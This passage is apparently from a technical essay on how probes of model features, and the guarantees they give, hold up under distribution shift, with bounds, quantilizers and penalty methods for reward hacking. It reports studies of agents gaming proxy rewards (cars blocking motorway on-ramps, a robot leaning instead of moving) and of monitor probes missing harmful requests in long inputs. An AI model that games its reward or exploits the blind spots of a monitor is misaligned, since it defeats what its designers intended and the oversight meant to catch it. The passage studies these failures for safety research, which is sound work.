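P(event) = average under q of [p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs at x, and 0 otherwise].

If a gauge sticks with probability 10⁻⁶, but someone can simulate it so that it sticks half the time, each simulated stuck state gets weight 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. A thousand draws contain about 500 stuck states, so the average weight per draw, which estimates the sticking probability, is about 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a typical error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need about a billion draws for the same precision.

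The method has to find inputs that cause the event, so it is about as hard as deliberately searching for errors. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but that hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Their alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, does not need an example of the event. It splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from each sample with the second part from every other, as if the parts were independent. About 66,000 real samples yield over four billion artificial ones. The independence assumption may fail, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

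Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison. However, many of the raw estimates were zero, which their scoring rule could not handle, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark with a scoring rule that accepts zeros and needs no adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

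Parulekar and Liu's method breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. If an activation must pass six thresholds to produce the token, and one in ten of the activations that reach each threshold passes it, the probability is 10⁻⁶. At each threshold the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the others and changes the copies at random before raising the threshold. The estimates were centred closer to the truth, but their errors varied more from token to token. The random changes follow a distribution fitted to typical activations, and where its tails were wrong, most visibly for hexadecimal strings, some estimates were far too low. When high and low estimates were penalised roughly equally, the method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of three models and tied on the third. When low estimates were penalised heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better.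 Someone who wants to bound a decoder's error rate should probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

These methods do not transfer directly to probes, because they require a computer to check whether the event has occurred. A computer can check which token a model ranks highest, but usually not whether a human concept applies. Wu and Hilton suggest making a vague event precise by asking another model whether it has occurred, for example whether a piece of code contains bugs. For a probe, this would estimate how often the probe disagrees with the other model, which makes errors of its own.

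They also suggest how to choose P when the worry is that a model behaves well only in training. One could construct a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, and estimate the chance of a catastrophic output under it. This would turn unvisited regions into rare states, which an estimator has some chance of detecting. An estimate of zero would still not show that the event has probability zero, since importance sampling also returns zero when it fails to find an example.

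### Floors and ceilings

A probe may score well even if the features contribute little. In the tank example, someone who always answers "full" is right 70% of the time without looking at the gauge. Garg proposes comparing every probe score with a *floor*, the score that some simple part of the input can achieve, and a *ceiling*, the best score that the full input could achieve.

For a numerical concept Y, the usual score is R², the share of Y's variance that the probe explains. If O is the simple information and I the full input, then

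floor = 1 − E[Var(Y|O)] / Var(Y), and ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Y|I)] / Var(Y).

The model computes its features from the input, so no probe can beat the ceiling, apart from sampling error. The ceiling equals 1 exactly when the input determines Y almost surely. Garg calls the gap between the two the *headroom*, and reports the fraction of it that the probe recovers:

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

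This can change how scores compare. On one collection of human cells, a probe on the gene-expression model scGPT had an R² of 0.81, with a floor of 0.60. On another, the R² was 0.57, with a floor of 0.13. The probe recovered similar fractions of the headroom on both, 57% and 52%.

Garg also computed floors for well-known probes of language models, using only short sequences of characters or words from the text. Probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 for the sequences alone. For the coordinates of places in New York City, the sequences gave an R² of 0.33, and the published probes gave 0.22 and 0.36. For place names around the world, the probes did clearly better than the sequences.

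A high floor is not evidence against refinement. If the wording of an input determines the concept under P, and the features record the wording, then the features also determine the concept under P. But a decoder that relies on the wording may fail when people start phrasing inputs differently.

One can sometimes design the data so that the floor is known in advance. In the task that Ravulapalli and colleagues use, each prompt pairs eight names with eight duties, adds random text and ends with a question about one name's duty. They kept the list of pairs fixed and changed only the name in the question. A probe that detects only which duties appear in the prompt, or which came last, would be right one time in eight. Averaged over 16 models, the measured accuracy was 0.371 higher than that.

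The ceiling matters most when the distribution changes, because the new inputs may contain less information about the concept. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. Each network received every study's estimate and sampling variance σᵢ², but not τ², the variance of the true effect between studies. The concept was the logarithm of the total precision, log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). Garg then shifted the data so that sampling noise dominated and the estimates contained less information about τ².

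| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor (sampling variances only) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling (full input) | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The features recovered about the same share of what was available in both cases, so the drop from 0.64 to 0.40 doesn't mean the features failed. Garg could calculate these ceilings exactly because the data came from a known formula. For the published language-model probes, the ceiling was known only for Othello. Garg set it to 1 for the others, which can understate the share recovered but not overstate it.

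### Three probes and a pooled probe

When a probe does worse under a new distribution Q, either the features no longer determine the concept or they determine it through a different decoder. Comparing three probes can distinguish these cases. The *original* probe is trained and tested on P, the *transferred* probe is trained on P and tested on Q, and the *retrained* probe is trained and tested on Q. A *pooled* probe, trained on a mixture of P and Q, shows whether a single decoder can serve both.

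The table gives the accuracy of each probe for the fuel tank, which is full 70% of the time under both distributions. The figures assume that training data is unlimited and that a probe ignores the dial's colour if the colour never varied in training. The pooled column is for an equal mixture of the two distributions.

| Change under Q | Original | Transferred | Retrained | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
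| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gauge jams at "full" | 100% | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Dial is reversed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Dial is reversed and painted red | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If the gauge's dial is reversed, retraining restores perfect accuracy because the features still determine the concept, even though a reading of "full" now means the tank is empty. Retraining does not help if the gauge jams, because the reading no longer depends on how full the tank is.

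If the reading X and the contents Y are coded as 0 and 1, the reversed dial has Y = X under P and Y = 1 − X under Q. The features determine the concept under each distribution separately but not under the mixture, because the same reading can occur with a full or an empty tank. The pooled probe can do no better than always answering "full", and if the tank were full only half the time, that would be no better than chance. Painting the reversed dials red shows which distribution applies, so the pooled probe can learn to reverse its answer for red dials.

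Let f_P and f_Q be decoders that are right almost surely under P and Q, respectively. A single decoder can be right almost surely under both exactly when the feature values on which f_P and f_Q disagree can be split into two parts, one with probability zero under P and the other with probability zero under Q. Such a decoder can use f_Q on the first part and f_P everywhere else. The features therefore need to distinguish P from Q only where f_P and f_Q disagree.

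The retrained and pooled probes need labelled examples from Q, so no one can run this test on a shift that has not happened yet. The retrained probe may score poorly because it is too simple, because it had too few examples or, as in Garg's experiment, because the input itself has become less informative. A pooled linear probe can also fail where a more flexible one would succeed. For example, if Z is 1 for a red dial and 0 otherwise, the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of X and Z is 1, and no linear rule can compute that. One should report the pooled probe's errors on P and Q separately, because if only 1% of the mixture comes from Q, a probe that is wrong on all of Q can still be 99% accurate overall.

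### Probes whose decoder changed

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Within one dataset, these sentences often seemed to share a simple concept, but sentences from another dataset could suggest a different one. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to each dataset covering only a narrow range of English. Here people inferred the decoder by reading examples, but fitting a probe to a single dataset can lead to the same mistake.

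Ruiz and colleagues applied the three-probe comparison to Pi0, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They trained it on sequences of tasks in simulation, mixing in examples from earlier tasks so it would not forget them. On the original scenes, it forgot almost nothing. When they changed the scenes, for example by moving the camera or adding sensor noise, success on earlier tasks often fell to nearly zero after the model learned one or two more tasks.

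They then fitted linear probes for the position of the robot's gripper and of the object it was handling. The transferred probe did worst of the three in 96.6% of comparisons for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. For the object, its median R² was −1.32 with features from the vision-and-language part of the model and −3.33 with features from the part that produces actions. A negative R² means the probe did worse than always guessing the average position. Retraining on the altered scenes usually recovered much of the loss, but not all of it. Most of the information about position therefore seems to have survived, but the original probe could no longer extract it.

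The size of those negative scores calls for some caution because the probes used ordinary least squares, with no penalty on large coefficients. If a direction in the features hardly varied in the original scenes, its coefficient was poorly constrained and could produce huge errors once the new scenes varied in that direction. The transferred probe could then fail even if the features encoded position in the same way as before. The study also covers only one model and one training run.

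Stacey and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict how correct a model's output was in question answering and summarising. They kept the test data fixed and made the training data progressively less similar to it. The table shows the ranking scores for one of the most robust probes, a small neural network that reads a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with AlignScore as the measure of correctness.

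| Training data | Short outputs | Long outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None: the model's own probability for its output | 0.57 | −0.01 |

For short outputs, the probe beat the model's own probability only when the probe's training data came from the same dataset as the test data. For long outputs, the probe's performance fell nearly to chance under most of the shifts.

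Linear probes worked reasonably well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset, so the information was still present. One of their analyses comes close to the three-probe design. They fitted a simple linear model to the activations and measured the rank correlation between its predictions and AlignScore, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A model fitted to other datasets had a correlation of 0.62 on its own training data, which overstates its accuracy, and −0.07 on a set of biomedical questions. A model fitted to the biomedical questions had a correlation of 0.35 on held-out examples from that set. The features therefore carried a signal on the biomedical questions, though a weaker one than elsewhere, but the model fitted to the other datasets did not detect it.

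Tests on the original distribution did little to predict which probes would fail. In a smaller comparison averaged over two language models, probes on the middle and last layers scored 0.58 and 0.52 on familiar data, but 0.25 and −0.05 when trained on a different task. Probes that averaged the features over all tokens of the answer scored 0.58 on familiar data, and probes that used only the last token scored 0.57. After a change of task, the scores were 0.25 and 0.09.

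### Long inputs and the effect of pooling

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts inputs of around a million tokens. Training on such long inputs takes a lot of computation, so they trained most of their probes only on shorter ones. They then hid harmful requests in long inputs that were mostly code.

A probe that averaged a linear score over all tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short inputs and 99.13% in long ones. Much of this increase comes from the averaging, because 500 suspicious tokens make up half of an input of 1,000 tokens but only one part in 2,000 of an input of a million. An *attention probe*, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 9.98% of attacks in short inputs and 87.88% in long ones.

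Adding long inputs to the training data cut the attention probe's misses on long inputs to 1.34%. Misses on short inputs stayed about the same, at 9.40%, while false alarms on ordinary long inputs rose from zero to 1.17%. The retrained probe is close to a pooled probe, and its success means one decoder can handle both lengths. Adding the long inputs also made training 22 times more expensive.

The researchers got much of the same benefit without long training inputs by changing how the probe combines scores. Their preferred version computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so harmless text elsewhere in the input cannot lower the score. It missed 3.03% of attacks in long inputs, with false alarms on 1.23% of ordinary ones. Taking the maximum can also increase false alarms, because a longer input has more chances for a harmless token to score highly.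 One version that took the highest single-token score in each of 20 channels missed no attacks in long inputs but raised false alarms on 82.14% of ordinary ones.

Pooling over one shift did not fix the problem under the others. The attention probe trained on long inputs still missed 29.34% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, even though its training data included such conversations.

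### Probes that kept working

Some probes transfer well to new datasets. Garg re-examined published probes that predict whether a statement is true, comparing their accuracy with a floor, the accuracy of predictions made from the wording alone. For statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, the floor was 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe's success on those datasets shows little. But probes trained on the number statements reached an accuracy of 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translations, where the floor was 0.49, no better than chance. What the probes had learned was therefore not tied to the vocabulary of the number statements.

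Negation has been a harder case. Stacey and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes of this kind did not generalise to negated statements. In Garg's comparison, probes trained on both plain and negated statements about cities scored 0.96 to 0.99 on negated statements about translations, against a floor of 0.50. The mixed training data may explain the difference. Training only on plain statements cannot separate truth from a property that accompanies truth in plain statements and falsehood in negated ones. Training on both kinds rules out a decoder that tracks this other property.

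Ravulapalli and colleagues tested whether a frozen probe could detect a model's mistakes on their task of matching names with duties. They checked whether the probe's answer agreed with the model's, and compared this method with using the model's own confidence. They scored both by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On familiar data, the probe's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.120 across six models. The average advantage was 0.100 under new vocabulary, new filler text or a different amount of interfering text, and the probe did better for every model under each of these changes.

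When they combined two changes, the advantage remained positive for five of the six models. For OLMoE-1B-7B, which had the smallest initial advantage, it fell to −0.081 under one combination and −0.149 under the other. The results compare the probe with the model's confidence, which may also get worse under a shift, so they do not show that the probe's own error rate stayed the same. The task is also artificial, and the rule linking names to duties was the same in every condition. The unchanged rule may be one reason the probe held up better here than in the studies of robots and of answer correctness, where much more changed at once.

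## Calculating how much survives a change of distribution

Retraining a probe on a new distribution Q requires labelled examples from Q, which nobody has before deployment. But the decoder's error under P and a measure of how much Q differs from P together limit how large the decoder's error under Q can be.

### When almost-sure agreement carries over

Let E be the decoder's exception set, so the decoder's error is P(E) under P and Q(E) under Q. Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. If the decoder is right almost surely under P, then P(E) = 0. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then Q(E) = 0 as well, so the decoder is right almost surely under Q.

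The proof assumes nothing about the decoder, the features or the size of the shift, so the result holds even if a state with probability one in a billion under P is common under Q. It fails only if Q gives positive probability to an event N that has probability zero under P. In that case, some concept matches the decoder's output everywhere outside N and differs from it on N, so the decoder is right about that concept almost surely under P but not under Q. The result therefore holds for every concept exactly when Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. For one particular concept, it is enough that Q(E) = 0.

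By Lebesgue's decomposition theorem, any distribution Q splits into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to P and a part that lies on a P-null set N. If N has probability s under Q, a decoder that is almost surely right under P has an error rate between 0 and s under Q. P gives no information about where in that range the error rate falls.

Here are the fuel tank's original distribution and two possible changes.

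| Gauge reads | Tank is | P | Drivers refuel less | Gauge sometimes sticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | full | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| empty | empty | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| full | empty | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| empty | full | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

If drivers refuel less, the probabilities change a lot, but no new state appears, so the decoder, which copies the gauge, is still always right. If the gauge sometimes sticks, 20% of the probability moves to states that are null under P, and the decoder is wrong in all of them. If the 20% moved instead to tanks of a colour never seen before, with working gauges, those states would also be null under P, but the decoder would make no errors.

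When the gauge sometimes sticks, it still reads "full" 70% of the time and the tank is still full 70% of the time, so someone who monitored only the readings or only the contents would notice no change. Absolute continuity has to hold for the joint distribution of the features and the concept, and it can fail even when each separately has the same distribution as before.

### Four bounds for a decoder that makes errors

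Suppose the decoder has a small error rate under P, P(E) = ε > 0. Let L be the density ratio, or how many times more likely a state is under Q than under P. The error rate under Q is the average under P of L × 1(E), where 1(E) is 1 for states in E and 0 for the rest. Four measures of the distance between P and Q can each be used to bound this average.

If L is at most M in every state, the average is at most M times the probability of E, so Q(E) ≤ Mε.

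The *total variation distance*, TV, is the largest difference between Q(A) and P(A) over all events A. Since E is one of those events, Q(E) ≤ ε + TV.

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the average under P of (L − 1)². The average of L is 1, so the average of L² is 1 + χ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the square root of the product of the average squares. Applying this to L and 1(E) gives Q(E) ≤ √(ε(1 + χ²)).

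The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average of ln L under Q, in units called nats. Merging states can never increase it, so we may merge all states into two, "decoder wrong" and "decoder right". With e = Q(E), this gives

KL ≥ e ln(e/ε) + (1 − e) ln((1 − e)/(1 − ε)).

The terms e ln e and (1 − e) ln(1 − e) sum to at least −ln 2, and −(1 − e) ln(1 − ε) is never negative. So KL ≥ e ln(1/ε) − ln 2, which rearranges to e ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/ε).

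| Known about the shift | Bound on the error under Q | Example with ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most M | Mε | M = 1,000 gives 0.001 |
| Total variation distance | ε + TV | TV = 0.01 gives about 0.01 |
| Chi-squared divergence | √(ε(1 + χ²)) | χ² = 999 gives about 0.032 |
| KL divergence | (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/ε) | KL = 5 nats gives about 0.41 |

The quantity 1 + χ² also equals the average of L under Q, so a density ratio of at most 1,000 implies a χ² of at most 999. This makes the first and third examples comparable, but the bound from χ² alone is about 32 times weaker.

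The KL bound is close to the true worst case unless the divergence is small. If Q raises the probability of the exception set from 10⁻⁶ to 0.411 and scales down everything else in proportion, the KL divergence is about 5 nats. When Q equals P, however, the bound is about 5%, although the error is still one in a million. For small shifts, it is better to solve the longer inequality above for e.

A more accurate decoder tightens some of the bounds much more than others. Cutting ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ divides the density-ratio bound by 100 and the chi-squared bound by 10, but only lowers the KL bound at 5 nats from 0.41 to 0.31. Getting that KL bound down to 1% would require an ε of about 10⁻²⁴⁷. The total variation bound barely changes, because all the shifted probability could fall on errors. But it is the only one of the four that remains finite when Q puts probability on P-null states. In the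 example of the sticking gauge, ε = 0 and TV = 0.2, so the bound is 20%, which equals the actual error.

### Estimating the quantities in the bounds

All four bounds depend on ε, and the rule of three limits how small an ε a test can establish. After a thousand examples without an error, the 95% upper limit on ε is about 0.003. With M = 1,000, the bound on the error under Q is then 3, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

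The maximum density ratio M is taken over every state, including those that appear in neither sample. If a group of states has probability 10⁻⁹ under P and 10⁻⁴ under Q, the ratio is 100,000. A thousand draws from each distribution would miss the group about nine times in ten. So M usually has to be derived from knowledge of how Q arises.

People often estimate density ratios by training a classifier to distinguish samples of P from samples of Q. With equal numbers of each, the odds that an ideal classifier assigns to Q equal the density ratio. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use this method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* to compare the states that a trained agent visits with those that a reference agent visits. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the average error of the estimated ratio shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the sample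 size, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. This average is taken under the reference distribution, so it gives little weight to the rare states where large ratios occur.

The same classifier gives only a lower limit on total variation (TV), but the bound needs an upper limit. If its accuracy is a on equal numbers of samples from the two distributions, TV is at least 2a − 1. Accuracy near 50% may mean that the distributions are close, or that the classifier is too weak to find the difference.

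Chi-squared divergence depends heavily on rare states that are far more likely under Q than under P. States with probability 10⁻¹² under P and 10⁻⁴ under Q add about 10,000 to χ², but a thousand draws from Q will probably contain none of them. The same states add only about 0.002 nats to the KL divergence, which is therefore easier to estimate. When P and Q are the outputs of two language models on the same prompts, one can estimate it by sampling from Q and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. This method can't be used for inputs that users write, because nobody knows their probabilities under either distribution. Although the KL divergence is the easiest measure to estimate, it gives the weakest guarantee per unit of shift.

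### Why long interactions are difficult

Small differences between distributions add up over a long sequence. Suppose P describes flips of a fair coin and Q flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. The KL divergence between them is about 0.0002 nats per flip. For independent flips the divergences add, so the total reaches 20 nats after 100,000 flips. If the state is the whole sequence and a decoder errs on one sequence in a million under P, the bounds on its error under Q are as follows.

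| Flips | From total variation | From chi-squared | From KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.0012 | 0.065 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.0074 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.998 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The maximum density ratio becomes useless even sooner. It is 1.02 for a single flip but 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 400 million, for a thousand. Without a guarantee, a decoder really can fail. Suppose a decoder is wrong exactly when more than 50.5% of the flips are heads. After about 226,000 flips, its probability of error is one in a million under the fair coin and 999,999 in a million under the biased one.

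Kakutani's theorem describes the limit. Take two infinite sequences of independent draws, and suppose that at each position i the two distributions pᵢ and qᵢ have the same null sets. Then the distributions of the infinite sequences either have the same null sets or are *mutually singular*, which means that some set of sequences has probability one under the first and zero under the second. There is no intermediate case. To find out which one applies, calculate the overlap

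ρᵢ = Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

at each position, summing over the possible outcomes. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are equal and less than 1 otherwise. The infinite sequences have the same null sets exactly when the product ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃… has a limit above zero.

For the two coins, the overlap is √(0.5 × 0.51) + √(0.5 × 0.49), or about 0.99995. The product of the overlaps is about 0.007 after 100,000 flips and tends to zero as the flips continue, so the distributions over infinite sequences are mutually singular. The law of large numbers shows this more directly, because the long-run proportion of heads is almost surely 0.50 for the first coin and 0.51 for the second, and no sequence has both. A decoder that fails on exactly the sequences whose long-run proportion of heads is 0.51 is almost surely right under P and almost surely wrong under Q.

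The theorem also shows how quickly a difference must shrink for the guarantee to hold. When the chance of heads at flip i differs from one half by a small amount δᵢ, the overlap falls short of 1 by about δᵢ²/2, so the sum of the δᵢ² must be finite. A difference of 0.01/i meets this condition, but 0.01/√i shrinks to zero too slowly.

Real interactions are finite, so absolute continuity can hold over the whole sequence even when the numerical bounds are already too weak to be useful. Each step depends on earlier ones, but the KL divergence of the sequence is still the sum of the average divergences at each step given what came before. A model that differs from its reference by 0.01 nats per token therefore reaches 20 nats after 2,000 tokens, a few pages of text.

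This applies to concepts that depend on the whole history, such as whether an agent has been assembling something dangerous piece by piece. For a concept that depends on one flip at a time, the density ratio is 1.02 however long the sequence is, so the error rate per flip can rise by at most 2%. That limit is no longer guaranteed when actions have lasting effects, because small early differences can then lead to situations that were very unlikely under P.

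### Shifts that the system causes

Sometimes the system itself changes the distribution. Suppose a decoder uses a model's features to score answers for correctness, and the model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The answers are all drawn from P, but the ones it keeps follow a different distribution Q, in which high-scoring answers are more common, including those the decoder scores highly by mistake.

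If the model picks the best of n independent answers, it can select an error only if at least one of the n is an error. That happens with probability at most nε, so selection multiplies the error rate ε by at most n, whatever the scoring rule. This bound is nearly exact when errors receive the highest scores, because any error among the n answers then leads to an error being selected. With n = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the error rate can reach about 0.1%.

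Here the maximum density ratio is known to be at most n without any estimation, which limits the error to 0.1% when choosing the best of 1,000. If there are no ties, this choice produces a KL divergence of ln n − 1 + 1/n, or about 5.9 nats. Someone who knew only the KL divergence would have to allow for an error of 48%.

A *quantilizer* applies the same kind of limit to an agent's actions. It ranks the actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, instead of taking the best action. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a safer alternative to maximisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced Taylor's work in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of a system whose only goal is to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

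Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer chooses any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Its error rate is therefore at most ε/q. Choosing from the top 10% multiplies the error rate by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. If harm can't be negative, the expected size of any harm that the ranking overlooks also grows by at most a factor of 1/q. No other strategy with the same limit on its density ratio does better on the estimated value, since the way to maximize that value is to give the top actions the largest probability allowed.

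One can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N samples from the base distribution and choosing at random among the best qN. On average Nε of the samples are errors, and each has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being chosen, so the probability of choosing an error is still at most ε/q.

Repeated use weakens these limits. If an agent chooses from the top half of its options at each of 20 independent steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. The factor per step is still 2 for harms that come from single actions, but the guarantee at ε = 10⁻⁶ no longer limits harms that come from the combination.

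*Unbounded* optimisation has no such limit. A system that searches for the highest-scoring state ends up putting all its probability on one or a few states. If the decoder is wrong there, the error rate is 100%, however small ε was. If ε is exactly zero, the decoder is almost surely correct on the best of n samples from P, for any finite n, but a search that constructs its own candidates can leave the support of P. Carey proves a matching result for agents that learn from demonstrations. When overlooked harms can be arbitrarily large, a strategy that ever takes an action the demonstrator never takes can perform arbitrarily badly.

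Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with faulty rewards. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although its true task was to move forward without falling. Agents trained to maximise the faulty reward scored highly on it in all three games but did badly at the true task. The quantilizers, which were neural networks trained to imitate the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations, did better than these agents in every game. They did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations in Hopper, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game that met the conditions for a guarantee. Carey points out that the networks learned from a sample of demonstrations and only approximated a quantilizer, so the factor of 1/q did not strictly apply to them.

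Researchers also disagree about whether such limits are practical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less strongly would restrict all of an agent's planning, and expects the method to lose too much performance to be worthwhile. The strength of this objection depends on ε. If the base distribution errs once in a million times and one error in a thousand is acceptable, the agent may select from the top 0.1%, which keeps most of the benefit in many tasks. If the base distribution errs once in a hundred times, there is almost no room to select. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to drawing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where such trusted distributions would come from. A record of human behaviour is the obvious candidate, but someone still has to establish how often it contains the relevant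 errors.

### Correlated proxies

Quantilizers limit the density ratio. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) limits the chi-squared divergence instead, and applies the idea to *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the reward it was given (the *proxy*) but badly on what its designers wanted. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on total commuting time. The two rewards are correlated among ordinary human drivers. But an agent that maximised average speed made its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

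They start from a *base policy*, a known and acceptable way of behaving. Its *occupancy measure* is the distribution of states and actions that it produces over time, with later steps counting for less. This plays the role of P, and the occupancy measure of the new policy plays the role of Q. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward under P is r, for some r above zero. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy had. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then

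true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where the gains are relative to the base policy and in units of each reward's standard deviation under P.

The proof resembles that of the chi-squared bound. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under P, and let D be the proxy minus r times the true reward. Under P, D has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean under Q is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). That mean equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, and rearranging gives the result.

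With a correlation of 0.8 and χ² = 1, the penalty is 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations then guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. With a correlation of exactly 1, the penalty disappears and D is zero almost surely under P, so the proxy determines the true reward almost surely. This relation also holds for every policy whose occupancy measure is absolutely continuous with respect to P.

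Laidlaw and colleagues turned the formula into a training method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty for divergence between the occupancy measures. They compared it with the usual practice for language models, which penalises differences between the two policies' *actions* in each state. They used five test environments: the traffic simulation; a pandemic simulation whose proxy left out political downsides; an insulin treatment simulation whose proxy was the cost of treatment; a language model with a small reward model as proxy for a larger one; and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs with the best penalty weight. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

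| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action penalty, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State–action occupancy penalty, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
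| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy in every simulation. With the chi-squared occupancy penalty, it achieved about 85% of the improvement over the base policy that an agent trained on the true reward achieved in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. The best method in the pandemic simulation was a KL penalty on the occupancy of states alone, which scored −10.24, still far below the −2.65 of the agent trained on the true reward.

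The insulin results show why penalising differences in actions may not be enough. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad family of penalties on action differences, including KL and chi-squared, cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward for every environment. For a language model that answers a single prompt, the action and occupancy penalties are the same, so the table has no separate occupancy result for it.

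Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards, but no policy makes the guaranteed gain positive. They also chose the best penalty weight using the true reward, which is unknown in any real application.

Liu and colleagues address the second problem by training the agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward that has the stated correlation with the proxy. For this worst case they derive the guarantee

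true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²),

in the same units. In the example above, with r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, it guarantees about 0.46 instead of 0.375. In tests on the same types of environment, their agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

They also found that the older method's agents still visited states that the reference policy never reached, where the theory gives no guarantee. The penalty for these states should have been enormous, but the classifier that estimated the density ratios had been trained too little to detect them. Training it longer greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, the classifier detected no such states for any agent, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed them. They also exclude any run that entered states the reference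 policy never reached from their worst-case scores, and report the share of such states separately, so the scores cover only the region where the guarantee applies.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether a suitable penalty weight exists. In four grid worlds, they took a cautious reference policy, a policy that hacked the reward and a policy trained on the true reward, and checked whether any weight would rank the true-reward policy above the other two. When the policies chose actions randomly but favoured those with higher estimated values, a suitable weight existed for all ten training runs in one grid world and for none in the other three. When the policies nearly always took the action with the highest estimated value, a suitable weight existed in between 0% and 60% of runs, depending on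 the grid world and the divergence. If the best policy behaves very differently from the reference, a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also rules out the best policy.

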